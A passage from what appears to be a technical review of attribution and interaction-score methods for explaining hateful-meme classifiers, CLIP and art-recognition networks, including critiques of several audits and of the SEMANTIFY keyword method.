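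With more than two features, the result depends on which other features are visible, and researchers have proposed several ways of averaging over the possibilities. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares some of them. One, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features. For f it gives ½ to the picture, ½ to the caption and 1 to the pair, which add up to 2 even though the output rises by only 1. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) restores completeness by giving 0 to each single feature and 1 to the pair.

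*Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses a different method, Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores to measure how much one feature affected the importance of another. For f, it gives ¼ to each of four cells: the picture with itself, the caption with itself, and the pair in both orders. The pair therefore gets ½ in total for f and 0 for g. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) extends the calculation to larger groups of features. Integrated Hessians also separates f from g, but its pair score of ½ shows that the size of an interaction depends on the method.

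These pair scores can help explain mistakes. *Explaining Explanations* compares two models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. DistilBERT, a transformer, classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. The pair scores showed that the convolutional network had mostly picked up negative combinations, such as "movie" with "bad".

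### Pair scores for CLIP

Interaction scores are a natural fit for CLIP, which compares an image with a text. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the same four-term difference. They take the similarity of the real image and caption, subtract the similarities with either one replaced by a baseline, and add the similarity of the two baselines. They then divide the result among pairs of image and text features:

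Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × [Σₖ Jₖᵢ Kₖⱼ] × (bⱼ − sⱼ)

Here a is the image, b is the caption, and r and s are their baselines. J and K hold the average gradients of the embeddings along the paths from the baselines, and k indexes the numbers in an embedding. Summing over the features within each patch and word piece gives one score per pair.

Moeller and colleagues tested the scores on objects that appear in both a photograph and its caption. With OpenAI's CLIP and about 3,500 captioned photographs, the highest-scoring patch for an object's name fell inside the hand-drawn box around the object 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the best alternative method. When they paired a word with a different object in the same photograph, the score was negative in about two thirds of cases, so a mismatch often lowers the similarity CLIP computes between a photograph and a caption. About half of the clear failures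 involved objects that usually appear together, such as those in bathrooms and offices.

All of these are literal matches between a word and the thing it names. The pair scores would not name an implied meaning, because the formula sums over k, the index of the numbers in the embedding, and those numbers are where CLIP would hold an association such as the frog's political use. Pair scores therefore have the summation problem too. Moeller and colleagues add that their scores are approximate. They also calculate them from a late layer of each network, where the value at one patch already includes information from other patches.

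Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use perturbation instead. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random parts of the image and caption many times and fits a simple formula to the similarity v(M) when only the parts in M are visible:

v(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The sums cover the visible parts and the pairs of visible parts. The user chooses p, the probability that each part stays visible. A high p keeps most of the meme visible, which avoids testing the model on unrecognisable fragments.

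Baniecki and colleagues tested this on images made from four photographs, paired with text naming the objects in them. They measured what share of the scores correctly linked words with patches. With four objects, methods that give one score per part got 0.28 to 0.37, methods that score pairs got 0.81 to 0.92, and guessing would get 0.25. The test favours pairwise methods because it measures links that the other methods do not produce, but those links are also why it matters for memes. In one example, the strongest link joined "doll" in the caption to the lettering "dollar" in the photograph. An ordinary heatmap could highlight both without showing that the model had matched them.

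FIxLIP scores convert into an ordinary heatmap by the formula eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ. The classifier f has single scores of 0 and a pair score of 1, while g has single scores of ½ and a pair score of 0. With p = ½, both convert to the same heatmap values, ½ and ½, so the heatmap loses the distinction between single and pair effects.

There are also many pairs to score. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 word pieces have 25,425 pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues usually score only the most promising ones. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by grouping words before scoring them. It studies a medical version of CLIP, which splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". A grammar program joins these pieces into a single phrase, which the method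 then hides or shows as a whole.

On long captions, grouping cut the number of features from more than 70 to fewer than 15 and gave a better fit after allowing for the number of terms. However, the separate word pieces did slightly better on a test that adds and removes the most important features. Phrases are easier to read, and "the right kidney" is more useful to a doctor than three separate words. But every phrase comes from the caption, so grouping the words of "look how many people love you" could produce "love you" but not the implied meaning, "nobody loves you".

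For the racist meme with the word "blast", a high score for the pair of "blast" and the man in traditional dress would be an improvement because it would show the moderator that neither part was enough alone. It would not show that the word suggests an explosion, or which stereotype makes the combination racist. Scores for groups of three would not provide this information either, because the stereotype is not part of the input.

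### Hiding an idea that has no location

Perturbation methods can hide only what occupies a place in the input. A grey square can't hide the frog's link to the alt-right without also hiding the frog, which is a cartoon, an animal and a patch of green. The change in the output reflects the loss of all of these at once. If hiding the frog returns it to its baseline, the output falls by 0.7 in both the symbol-based and the cartoon-based network.

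The insult in the tumbleweed meme has no single location. Hiding either the tumbleweed or the caption removes the insult. That also limits methods that score concepts by masking them. The method in *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026), for example, must locate the patches that show a concept before it can hide them.

A tester can also replace part of an image instead of covering it. She could swap the frog for another cartoon frog that has no political history, much as a benign confounder replaces a meme's picture. If the frog's contribution then fell from 0.7 to −0.2, the network must be responding to that particular frog rather than to cartoons in general. This is useful evidence about the frog's political meaning, which nobody can cover up. But the tester needs to suspect that meaning before she can choose a suitable replacement, and she can't learn it from the heatmap. The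 result would also fit a network that had only learned to react to the shape of the frog's eyes.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns faithfulness rather than vocabulary, so it is separate from the previous four arguments. They ask whether a user can predict from a score how a small change in one feature will affect the model's output. For example, would making a pixel slightly brighter raise or lower the output?

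The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range under study, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet this condition.

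Suppose the user has a rule that turns a score into the answer "rises" or "falls". Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right among all the models whose output rises. Sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right among all the models whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for every possible rule:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule that uses only the scores is guaranteed to do better.

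An example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal F(1) − F(0), whatever the model outputs in between. Suppose one model's output rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and keeps rising. Another's also starts at 0 but climbs to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models give the feature a score of 1, but increasing it slightly from x = 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The full proof shows that models with any local behaviour can receive any score.

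The guarantee fails in the worst case, because specificity and sensitivity both refer to the least favourable model. The theorem therefore does not show that scores mislead users about most networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, on average across a simple family of randomly chosen one-feature models, the sign of the score is wrong about the direction of the output between a quarter and half of the time.

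They then ran experiments on trained networks. On three sets of small images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, plain gradients and LIME all performed close to random guessing. But these tests changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. A moderator is more likely to ask whether a whole frog mattered, so the results may have little bearing on her question.

Some questions about behaviour have reliable answers. Plain gradients correctly show whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, the user can run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's reliance on ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, as long as the output cannot change too abruptly.

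Sarpong and Commey misleadingly describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Integrated Gradients does satisfy completeness and linearity. The theorem also does not rule out naming concepts. A method that predicted every response to every pixel would fall outside the theorem, but it still would not name a concept such as "racism".

### When the evidence is something missing

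A classifier can also rely on the absence of an object. In *What is Missing?* (2026), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can have a steady source of activation and a negative weight from another neuron that detects the concept, so it is most active when the concept is missing.

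Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. For an image without a green pixel, Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, which supplied a steady activation. It could not highlight a green pixel because the image had none.

Their solution, non-target attribution, keeps the same output but changes the image. To explain the output for "no green pixel", they calculate scores on images that do contain a green pixel. The green pixel then gets a negative score, which indicates that its presence counts against the label. Attribution maps are noisy, so a negative score is not proof, and they also look for image patches that minimize a neuron's activation.

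Larger networks also appear to use the absence of features. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a late layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and pasted a patch into a corner of each image. Random patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while patches chosen because they suppressed the neuron lowered it to 0.03. Neurons that respond to one breed of dog are often suppressed by features of similar breeds.

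A bias can also go unnoticed when it depends on something being absent. In one experiment, every harmless skin lesion in the training photographs had a coloured patch beside it, and no cancerous lesion did. Hesse and colleagues trained a network with a penalty for scores on the patch when it predicted "harmless". They then tested it on photographs with the patches beside the cancerous lesions, and it recognised only 17% of the cancers. It had still learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Adding non-target attribution to the penalty raised the figure to 43% but roughly doubled the amount of computation.

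Absent objects therefore weaken the simple claim that attribution can explain only what is in the picture. But a missing green pixel or dog's snout can appear in another image, and once a researcher finds such an image, attribution can score the feature there. Hateful memes about the same stereotype may share no visible feature, and in each the scores can fall only on whatever triggers the association.

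The tumbleweed meme contains both kinds of missing evidence. A classifier could encode the absence of people, and non-target attribution could reveal this when applied to the version with the crowd, where the people would get negative scores for "insult". The moderator would then know that the landscape matters because it is empty, but she would still have to work out that the emptiness means "nobody loves you".

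## What attribution has found in classifiers of hateful memes and symbolic images

Researchers have used attribution to audit trained classifiers, either by adding up scores over hundreds of memes or by examining a few mistakes closely. Examining mistakes has exposed real faults. The total scores, used mostly to compare how much a classifier relies on pictures and on captions, have produced contradictory results.

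### An early audit of four meme classifiers

In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) audited VisualBERT and ViLBERT, a similar model that processes image regions and words in two linked streams. They trained two versions of each model on the Hateful Memes dataset, only one of which had already been trained on captioned photographs.

They then compared the contributions of text and image on 500 memes. For each meme, they calculated gradients for the words and the image regions, normalised them by their magnitude, and added them up separately for text and image. They left out the empty tokens that pad short captions. The averages were:

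| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| ViLBERT, first trained on captioned photographs | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| VisualBERT | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| VisualBERT, first trained on captioned photographs | 3.1 | 6.4 |

The image total was higher in all four models, so Hee and colleagues concluded that the image contributes more to the decision. But each meme had 100 image regions and an average of only 14 words, and a sum of 100 numbers tends to be larger than a sum of 14. Dividing VisualBERT's totals by these counts gives about 0.21 per word and 0.08 per region, which reverses the ranking. Some words are split into pieces, so captions have somewhat more pieces than words, but the two figures would be equal only if the average caption had about 39 pieces.

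Hee and colleagues noticed the imbalance and suggested that the models may favour the input with more features. But even without such a preference, the totals could differ simply because the image sum has more terms.

The normalisation may make this worse. Hee and colleagues describe it only in words, and one reading is that they scaled each list of gradients so that the squares of its values add up to 1. In that case, n equal gradients would add up to √n, which is 3.7 for 14 words and 10 for 100 regions. This would favour the image heavily, whatever the model relied on. The text totals barely differ across the four models, which fits this reading but does not prove it.

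### False alarms caused by single words

The same audit was more successful with individual mistakes. Hee and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to score the words of harmless memes that VisualBERT had flagged as hateful. In the caption "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker", the pieces of "dishwasher" and the word "sandwich" scored high. VisualBERT's self-attention also linked these words strongly to the part of the picture showing a woman. "Dishwasher" is a common insult for women in hateful memes, so the model had probably learned to flag the word whenever a woman appeared with it. But many people would find this joke sexist, so the "harmless" label may be partly at fault.

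The model's mistake is clearer with the other caption, "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries". The word "Islamic" stood out in the attribution, and self-attention linked it only weakly to the picture. Hee and colleagues inferred that the model was biased against the word, whatever the image showed.

Attribution worked here because the suspected fault was sensitivity to a visible word. "Islamic" has its own score, and a reader can see without special knowledge that the word is not evidence of hate. The word "Posting" revealed the flaw in the classifier of religious messages in the same way.

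Even so, the scores only partly identify the cause. Some hateful memes in the dataset insult Muslims with a slur about goats. VisualBERT may react to "Islamic" in any sentence, or it may have learned the slur and reacted to "Islamic" and "goat" together. A high score for "Islamic" fits both explanations. A tester could separate them by changing "goat" to "lamb" and checking whether the model still flags the caption. Bhaskar and colleagues made memes in ten versions, one for each target group, which would allow a larger test of whether the group alone changes the label. Two examples are too few to show how common the fault is.

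Hee and colleagues also looked for signs that VisualBERT understood such slurs. In a hateful meme that calls a woman a dishwasher, the word piece "er" had strong attention links to seven regions containing her. They displayed the four sets of links that showed this best, so the example shows only that such links exist somewhere in the network. A link between "dishwasher" and a woman also does not express the idea that women belong in the kitchen. The false alarm had similar links, which suggests they are poor evidence of understanding.

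### The audit of COVID-19 memes

In *Understanding the Generalizability of Hateful Memes Detection Models Against COVID-19-related Hateful Memes*, Guo, Vishwamitra and colleagues tested whether older classifiers would work on a new subject. They collected memes posted on Twitter between February 2020 and April 2021, labelled 5,000 by hand, and judged 1,340 of those to be hateful, including some that attacked Asian people. They then ran three of Facebook AI's meme classifiers: two versions of VisualBERT, and MMBT, which feeds image features into BERT alongside the words.

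The classifiers missed most of the hateful memes. MMBT found 32% of them, and the two versions of VisualBERT found 15% and 3%. Their accuracy was 70% to 74%, about the same as the 73% that a program that flagged nothing would have scored.

Guo and colleagues then compared the contributions of text and image on the hateful memes. The image total was about twice the text total for both versions of VisualBERT and about nine times as large for MMBT. But when they hid one input at a time, by blacking out the image or replacing the words with empty tokens, text ranked above image. MMBT found 16% of the hateful memes from the text alone and none from the image alone. For the better version of VisualBERT, the figures were 5% and 1%.

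For one meme, MMBT's gradient total was 66.8 for the image and 7.7 for the text, yet the model classified the meme correctly from the text alone and failed with the image alone. Guo and colleagues suspected that the model was giving the image too much importance. But both results can be correct, because gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input, not whether the model can classify the meme from that input alone.

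A gradient measures the effect of a small change to the complete meme, so saturation can give the text a small gradient even when the text determines the label. Hiding the image, by contrast, tests whether the text alone is enough to produce that label.

Gradient size also depends on the units of the input. If a developer divided every image feature by 10 and multiplied the weights that receive those features by 10, the classifier would give the same outputs, but its image gradients would be ten times as large. Multiplying each gradient by its input cancels this effect. Guo and colleagues say they did this, although the formula they print only adds up gradients. Multiplying by the input would not solve the saturation problem or correct for the different numbers of words and regions.

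Hiding an input can also mislead, because few real memes have a black picture or no words. VisualBERT detected 15% of the hateful memes with both inputs, but only 5% from the text alone and 1% from the image alone, so the results do not show that the pictures were useless. The model may have combined the inputs to detect a meaning that neither contained, or it may have added two weak signals that together passed the threshold for a label.

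### Estimates of how much the text matters

In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) used Shapley values, which measure the effect of revealing each part of the input. They divided each image into roughly as many patches as the caption had word pieces, which avoids the imbalance in Hee and colleagues' audit. Their classifier processed the words and the picture in separate networks and joined the results near the end. On average, the text accounted for 83% of the total contribution.

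When Aggarwal and colleagues retrained the classifier with a machine-written description of the picture added to each caption, the text's share fell to 52%, even though the model had more text. They suggest that the descriptions led the model to rely more on the matching parts of the image. Even so, the classifier's score on the Hateful Memes dataset fell from 0.62 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to hateful and harmless memes.

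The text's Shapley value includes part of any effect that depends on both the text and the picture, so a share of 83% does not mean that the text was sufficient 83% of the time.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could transfer between three collections of memes: the Hateful Memes dataset, a set about COVID-19 and American elections, and a set about women. VisualBERT scored between 0.66 and 0.85 on the kind of memes it had trained on, but its best scores on the other sets were between 0.44 and 0.60. A text-only version of BERT, trained on about 107,000 posts from hate-speech datasets and given only the words of the memes, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the more cautious conclusion is that neither classifier transferred well, though Aggarwal and colleagues take the results as evidence that the text is what allows classifiers to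 transfer.

In their most informative test, they took 100 hateful memes showing famous people and made two altered copies of each, one with new words and one with a different person, for example Adolf Hitler in place of Anne Frank. The classifier trained on the Hateful Memes dataset scored 0.75 on the copies with new words but only 0.43 on those with a new person. It evidently made little use of who was in the picture. Its image network, ResNet, is a standard object recogniser that may never have learned to identify these people.

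Miyanishi and Nguyen (2024), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, also replaced parts of memes, using the benign confounders in the Hateful Memes dataset. They defined the joint effect of picture and caption as:

F(hateful meme) − F(same caption, harmless picture) − F(same picture, harmless caption)

If a classifier gives these three memes 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the effect is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. This resembles the pairwise interaction score, but it replaces the parts instead of hiding them and leaves out the fourth term, the score when both parts are absent.

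Miyanishi and Nguyen found 162 hateful memes with suitable confounders. Most had either a harmless picture or a harmless caption made for them, but not both, so they filled in the missing ones with randomly chosen pictures or captions. They compared the effect for memes with a purpose-made picture and memes with a purpose-made caption. The difference was larger for VisualBERT than for two similar models, Oscar and UNITER. They interpreted this as a bias towards text, which is nearly the opposite of what Hee and colleagues concluded about VisualBERT.

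Miyanishi and Nguyen also applied Integrated Gradients to the attention links in each model's last layer. The overall scores did not distinguish the models, and differences appeared only when they separated links between words, links between image regions, and links from words to regions. VisualBERT's scores were highest for links that involved words. This supports the earlier argument that adding up effects can hide how a model works.

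However, the separated scores cannot reliably replace the causal test. Miyanishi and Nguyen trained a small program to predict the causal effect from the scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.94 for VisualBERT but only 0.61 for Oscar.

These studies give little support to the claim that meme classifiers generally rely more on images than on text. They also do not show that text always matters more, because they used different models and measured different things. The two inputs are hard to separate, since a meme's caption is usually printed on the picture and an image network may respond to the lettering. The model in *Which Ads to Show?* (2019) predicts how attractive an advertisement is, and Grad-CAM maps suggested that printed text strongly influenced the image part of the model. A high attribution score for the image may therefore partly reflect the words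 printed on it.

### Symbols in paintings

Christian paintings are a useful comparison because art historians have recorded the meanings of saints' conventional symbols. In *Comparing CAM Algorithms for the Identification of Salient Image Features*, Pinciroli Vago, Milani and colleagues (2021) studied a network that recognises ten saints. They drew 2,957 boxes around symbols in 823 paintings and compared the boxes with maps from Grad-CAM and three related methods.

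The maps often covered the symbols that an art historian would use. *A Data Set and a Convolutional Model for Iconography Classification in Paintings* (2020) reports similar results, with maps that highlighted Saint Jerome's lion in one painting and his red cardinal's hat in others. Pinciroli Vago and colleagues also found maps that highlighted a bird beside John the Baptist and an hourglass beside Jerome, which are genuine but less common symbols that were missing from the annotators' list.

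This success resembles the discovery of "Islamic" as a trigger. A lion is visible in a definite place, and the art historian already knows what it means. The map does not show why a lion stands for Jerome, and the network can classify the painting without that information, because it only has to learn that paintings with lions tend to be labeled "Jerome".

Some maps are ambiguous even about visible figures. In a painting of the baptism of Christ, the map for John the Baptist covered both men. The network had no label for Christ, who appears beside John in many of the paintings. It may have mistaken Christ for John or used Christ as a clue that John was present. *Recognizing Characters in Art History Using Deep Learning* (2020) describes a network that distinguishes Mary from the angel Gabriel. In one painting that it correctly labelled "Mary", the map centred on the position of her hands.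 A reader can see that the gesture mattered but has to work out what it signifies.

### Abstract words and spread-out maps

Some researchers have applied heatmaps to more abstract ideas. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, tested seven heatmap methods on CLIP. In one study, 33 people, mostly with basic training in art history, marked where they saw a given concept in a painting, then ranked the seven maps by how well each matched their marks. Their rankings largely agreed for concrete things, scoring 0.71 for a snake and 0.83 for flowers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less about "lustful" in a portrait of a musician, and no method was a clear favourite. These rankings measure how plausible people found the maps, not whether the maps were faithful to CLIP.

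Schneider argues that a heatmap cannot recover a concept that the model has not learned. In a painting of the crucifixion, for example, the methods gave inconsistent maps for "thief", which Schneider takes as a sign that CLIP has no stable concept of a thief that applies to such scenes. That is possible, but the method can also be at fault. On one set of paintings, Grad-CAM located the named figure or object acceptably in 27% of cases, while a method designed for CLIP did so in 52% with the same network. A map may also be diffuse because the evidence is spread across the image, as with the sepia tint of the "retro" photographs. A diffuse map therefore cannot show whether a model lacks a concept.

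In *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between concrete and abstract words on a larger scale. They asked a small vision-language model to describe 1,000 popular paintings and made a heatmap for each of 12,878 phrases. On average, the brightest tenth of the map held 30% of the total activation for concrete objects and 26% for moods such as "serene". Perfectly even activation would give 10%. The difference is small, but it remained when they compared phrases of the same length.

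As in the meme audits, attribution for paintings is most informative when the evidence is something visible that the viewer already knows how to interpret, and vaguer when the evidence is style or mood.

Fanelli and colleagues also checked the artists and titles the model gave for the paintings. About 82% of the artists it named were correct, but only 28% of the titles. For example, it recognised Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass* as a Manet but called it *Olympia*, the title of another of his paintings. Neither the strength of a map nor its concentration helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the model named the right artist, 93% of the evidence came from the image rather than from words already written, compared with 85% when it named the wrong one. That difference was too small to identify individual mistakes reliably, and there was no clear difference for titles.

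## A comparison of highlighted words with keywords from outside the meme

Attribution could expose a trigger word such as "Islamic", but when the meaning is only implied, the highlighted words can seem irrelevant. *SEMANTIFY* (Bandyopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racist meme that a classifier flagged as offensive. Integrated Gradients highlighted "Mexican", "Child" and "Good", from which a reader learns little about what is wrong with the meme. The paper's own method, also called SEMANTIFY, returned "Racism", "Slavery", "Refugees" and "Racist".

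SEMANTIFY can return words from outside the meme because it searches a language model's vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word pieces instead of the meme's own text. These keywords are clearly closer to the meme's meaning, but the evidence that they explain the classifier's decision is weaker.

### A classifier that completes a sentence

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues built their classifier from two existing networks. The first is CLIP, which turns the picture and the caption into embeddings of 512 numbers each. The classifier combines them by multiplication:

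M = AveragePool(Uᵀf ∘ Vᵀi)

Here f is the caption's embedding, i is the picture's, and U and V are matrices of trained weights. The symbol ∘ means multiplying two lists number by number, and the pooling step shortens the result by averaging neighbouring numbers. The multiplication lets the classifier respond to a particular pairing of picture and caption instead of only adding up separate evidence from each.

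The second network is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which predicts the next word of a text. GPT-2 receives the meme's text, a machine-written description of the picture, and m, a list of 1,024 numbers calculated from M. It also receives a preliminary guess at the label, which a smaller network makes from M. The input ends with the words "This meme is", and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Hateful Memes dataset to continue with either "offensive" or "normal".

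The classifier reached 75.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 73.5. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Without m, F1 was only about 57, so CLIP's embeddings helped the classifier considerably.

GPT-2 chooses between the labels by calculating how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. SEMANTIFY takes its keywords from the words other than the labels.

### The four filters

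The first filter keeps the words to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability after "This meme is". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tried keeping between 500 and 3,500 words.

The second filter uses the gradient g of the output with respect to m, which is the direction in which a small change to m would raise the output fastest. It multiplies each number in a word's GPT-2 embedding e by the matching number in g and adds up the results. It then keeps the word if this total, e·g, is close to zero:

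|e·g| ≤ ε

The limit ε was 0.1 in most of the experiments.

The third filter uses CLIP to compare each remaining word with the meme and keeps the 20 most similar words. In the written description, the words are compared with m, but m has 1,024 numbers and CLIP's embeddings have 512. The researchers presumably ran the published algorithm, which uses CLIP's embedding of the meme image instead.

In the fourth filter, GPT-2 writes a short text prompted by each word and then classifies the word together with that text. SEMANTIFY discards the word if this label differs from the meme's. The four most likely remaining words become the explanation.

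Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reason that a word that flips the prediction cannot be causally related to it. Even if that is right, a word that preserves the prediction did not necessarily help cause it. For example, "disgusting" would probably lead GPT-2 to "offensive" no matter why the meme was flagged. Some of the same researchers examined causes more directly in a separate study of concepts.

### The theorem behind the second filter

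It may seem odd to look for words whose product with the gradient is close to zero. Moving m slightly towards such a word would barely change the output, so the word looks irrelevant to the decision. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues justify the filter with a theorem about what happens after m takes a small step of size γ along the gradient:

m⁺ = m + γ∇f(m)

e·∇f(m⁺) > ρ × e·∇f(m), where ρ > 1

They conclude that a word whose product starts near zero will have a positive product after the step. They say such words add variety to the explanation while remaining relevant to the prediction.

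The theorem assumes that f is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, like a bowl. A function that does this everywhere grows without limit, but a classifier's probability cannot exceed 1, so the assumption can hold for a probability only within a limited region, if at all.

The conclusion also fails for the simple bowl-shaped function f(m) = ½(m₁² + m₂²), whose gradient at m is m. At m = (1, 0), the dot product of the gradient and a word embedding of (0, 1) is 0. The step moves m to (1 + γ, 0), where the dot product is still 0, but the theorem requires it to be greater than 0.

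Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also found that the words to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability tended to have products near zero, and they take this as support for the theorem. But words that had nothing to do with the decision would probably have small products too, because two unrelated directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine of magnitude around 0.03.

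When the first filter was already in use, adding the second changed how well the keywords alone predicted the classifier's output by at most one point out of 100. The flaws in the theorem therefore do not make the keywords wrong, but they mean that only the experiments support them.

### Predicting the classifier's output from its explanation

The main experiments measure simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's output. The observer, called a simulator, can be a person or another model. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained a second model as the simulator.

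*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways a simulator can succeed even when the explanation is poor. The simulator may be able to guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation may give the output away, which is called leakage. For example, "this meme is offensive" leaks the output completely without giving a reason for it.

Their leakage-adjusted score, LAS, starts by splitting the examples into two groups. In the leaking group, the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. In the other group, it cannot. The score is the average of the two groups' gains:

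gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

LAS = ½ × (gain in the leaking group + gain in the other group)

Suppose the simulator can predict the classifier's output from the keywords alone for 80 of 100 memes. Among those 80, it gets 64 right from the meme and 76 when it also has the keywords, a gain of 15 percentage points. Among the other 20, adding the keywords lowers the number it gets right from 15 to 12, a loss of 15 points. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 88%, but LAS is zero because it gives the two groups equal weight.

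Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. The adjustment checks whether explanations also help when they don't leak the answer.

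Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compared 11 settings of SEMANTIFY with random words and four attribution methods. The first two columns of numbers are the simulator's F1 scores. The simulator scored 79 when given only the meme.

| Source of the keywords | Keywords alone | Meme and keywords | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 40 | 79 | 0.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 59 | 79 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 65 | 79 | 0.002 |
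| Plain gradients | 68 | 79 | −0.4 |
| Input times gradient | 69 | 79 | −0.4 |
| SEMANTIFY | 74 to 88 | 82 to 85 | −0.9 to 2.7 |

SEMANTIFY's keywords predicted the classifier's output best in every setting. In the best setting, four keywords predicted the output better than the meme itself did, with a score of 88 against 79. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take these results as evidence that the keywords are faithful to the classifier. But by Hase and colleagues' definition, being able to predict the output from the explanation alone indicates leakage, so the first column cannot show whether the keywords are faithful.

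The LAS column is more informative, and the differences there are small. The highest score, 2.7, came from keeping 3,500 likely words with ε at 0.1. In that setting, the simulator scored 79 with the meme alone, 85 with the keywords alone, and 85 with both. Roughly, if F1 is treated as accuracy, adding the keywords would have raised the simulator's score by about 7 points on memes where they revealed the output and lowered it by about 2 points on the rest.

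A score of 2.7 may also be hard to tell from zero. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues averaged five runs but reported no margins of error. When Hase and colleagues calculated LAS on about 1,000 commonsense questions, the margins of error were mostly between 2 and 4 points.

### Keywords that give away the label

SEMANTIFY's first and fourth filters both favour words that reveal the label. GPT-2 learned to put the label straight after "This meme is", and its input already includes a preliminary guess, so the other words it assigns high probability to in that position will probably suit the label too. The score from keywords alone rose from 74–76 to 84–88 when the first filter was added, and was highest when that filter kept only 500 words.

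The fourth filter keeps a word only if it leads GPT-2 to the label the meme received. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that switching this filter off made the scores considerably worse, and concluded that it is essential. Some of that effect follows from the design, because the filter selects words that predict the label and the test then measures how well they predict it.

A further check, in which the keywords were given back to the classifier along with the meme, has the same problem. The classifier's confidence in its original label rose in 86% of cases, by an average of 0.06, and the label stayed the same in 97%. Keywords that had already passed the fourth filter would probably have this effect whether or not they reflected the reason for the original label.

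A useful comparison would be a program that returns the word "offensive" for every flagged meme and "normal" for every other. Its keywords would predict the classifier's output perfectly without explaining it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline of this kind on text classifiers, including one that assigns occupations to short biographies. Their simulators were language models that had to learn a classifier's behaviour from examples and explanations. The researchers replaced labels such as "surgeon" with "Class_0" to stop the simulators from simply doing the task themselves. The baseline explained Class_0 with the word "surgeon", and it beat every other concept-based method they tried. The researchers recommend including such a baseline whenever labels are hidden in this way. SEMANTIFY did not hide its labels, but the baseline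 would be just as useful there.

An explanation can reveal the output without containing any word like "offensive". *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines L2X, a method that trains one network to select the important pixels of an image and another to classify the image from those pixels. On pictures of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96% accuracy from a single pixel per picture. One pixel cannot show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The selecting network had recognised the digit from the whole picture and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, which the second network had learned to decode.

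SEMANTIFY does not train its filters together with the simulator, so training does not push the filters toward a code like this. But the simulator learns from many keyword lists and can pick up any regular link between words and labels, including links unrelated to why the classifier flagged a meme.

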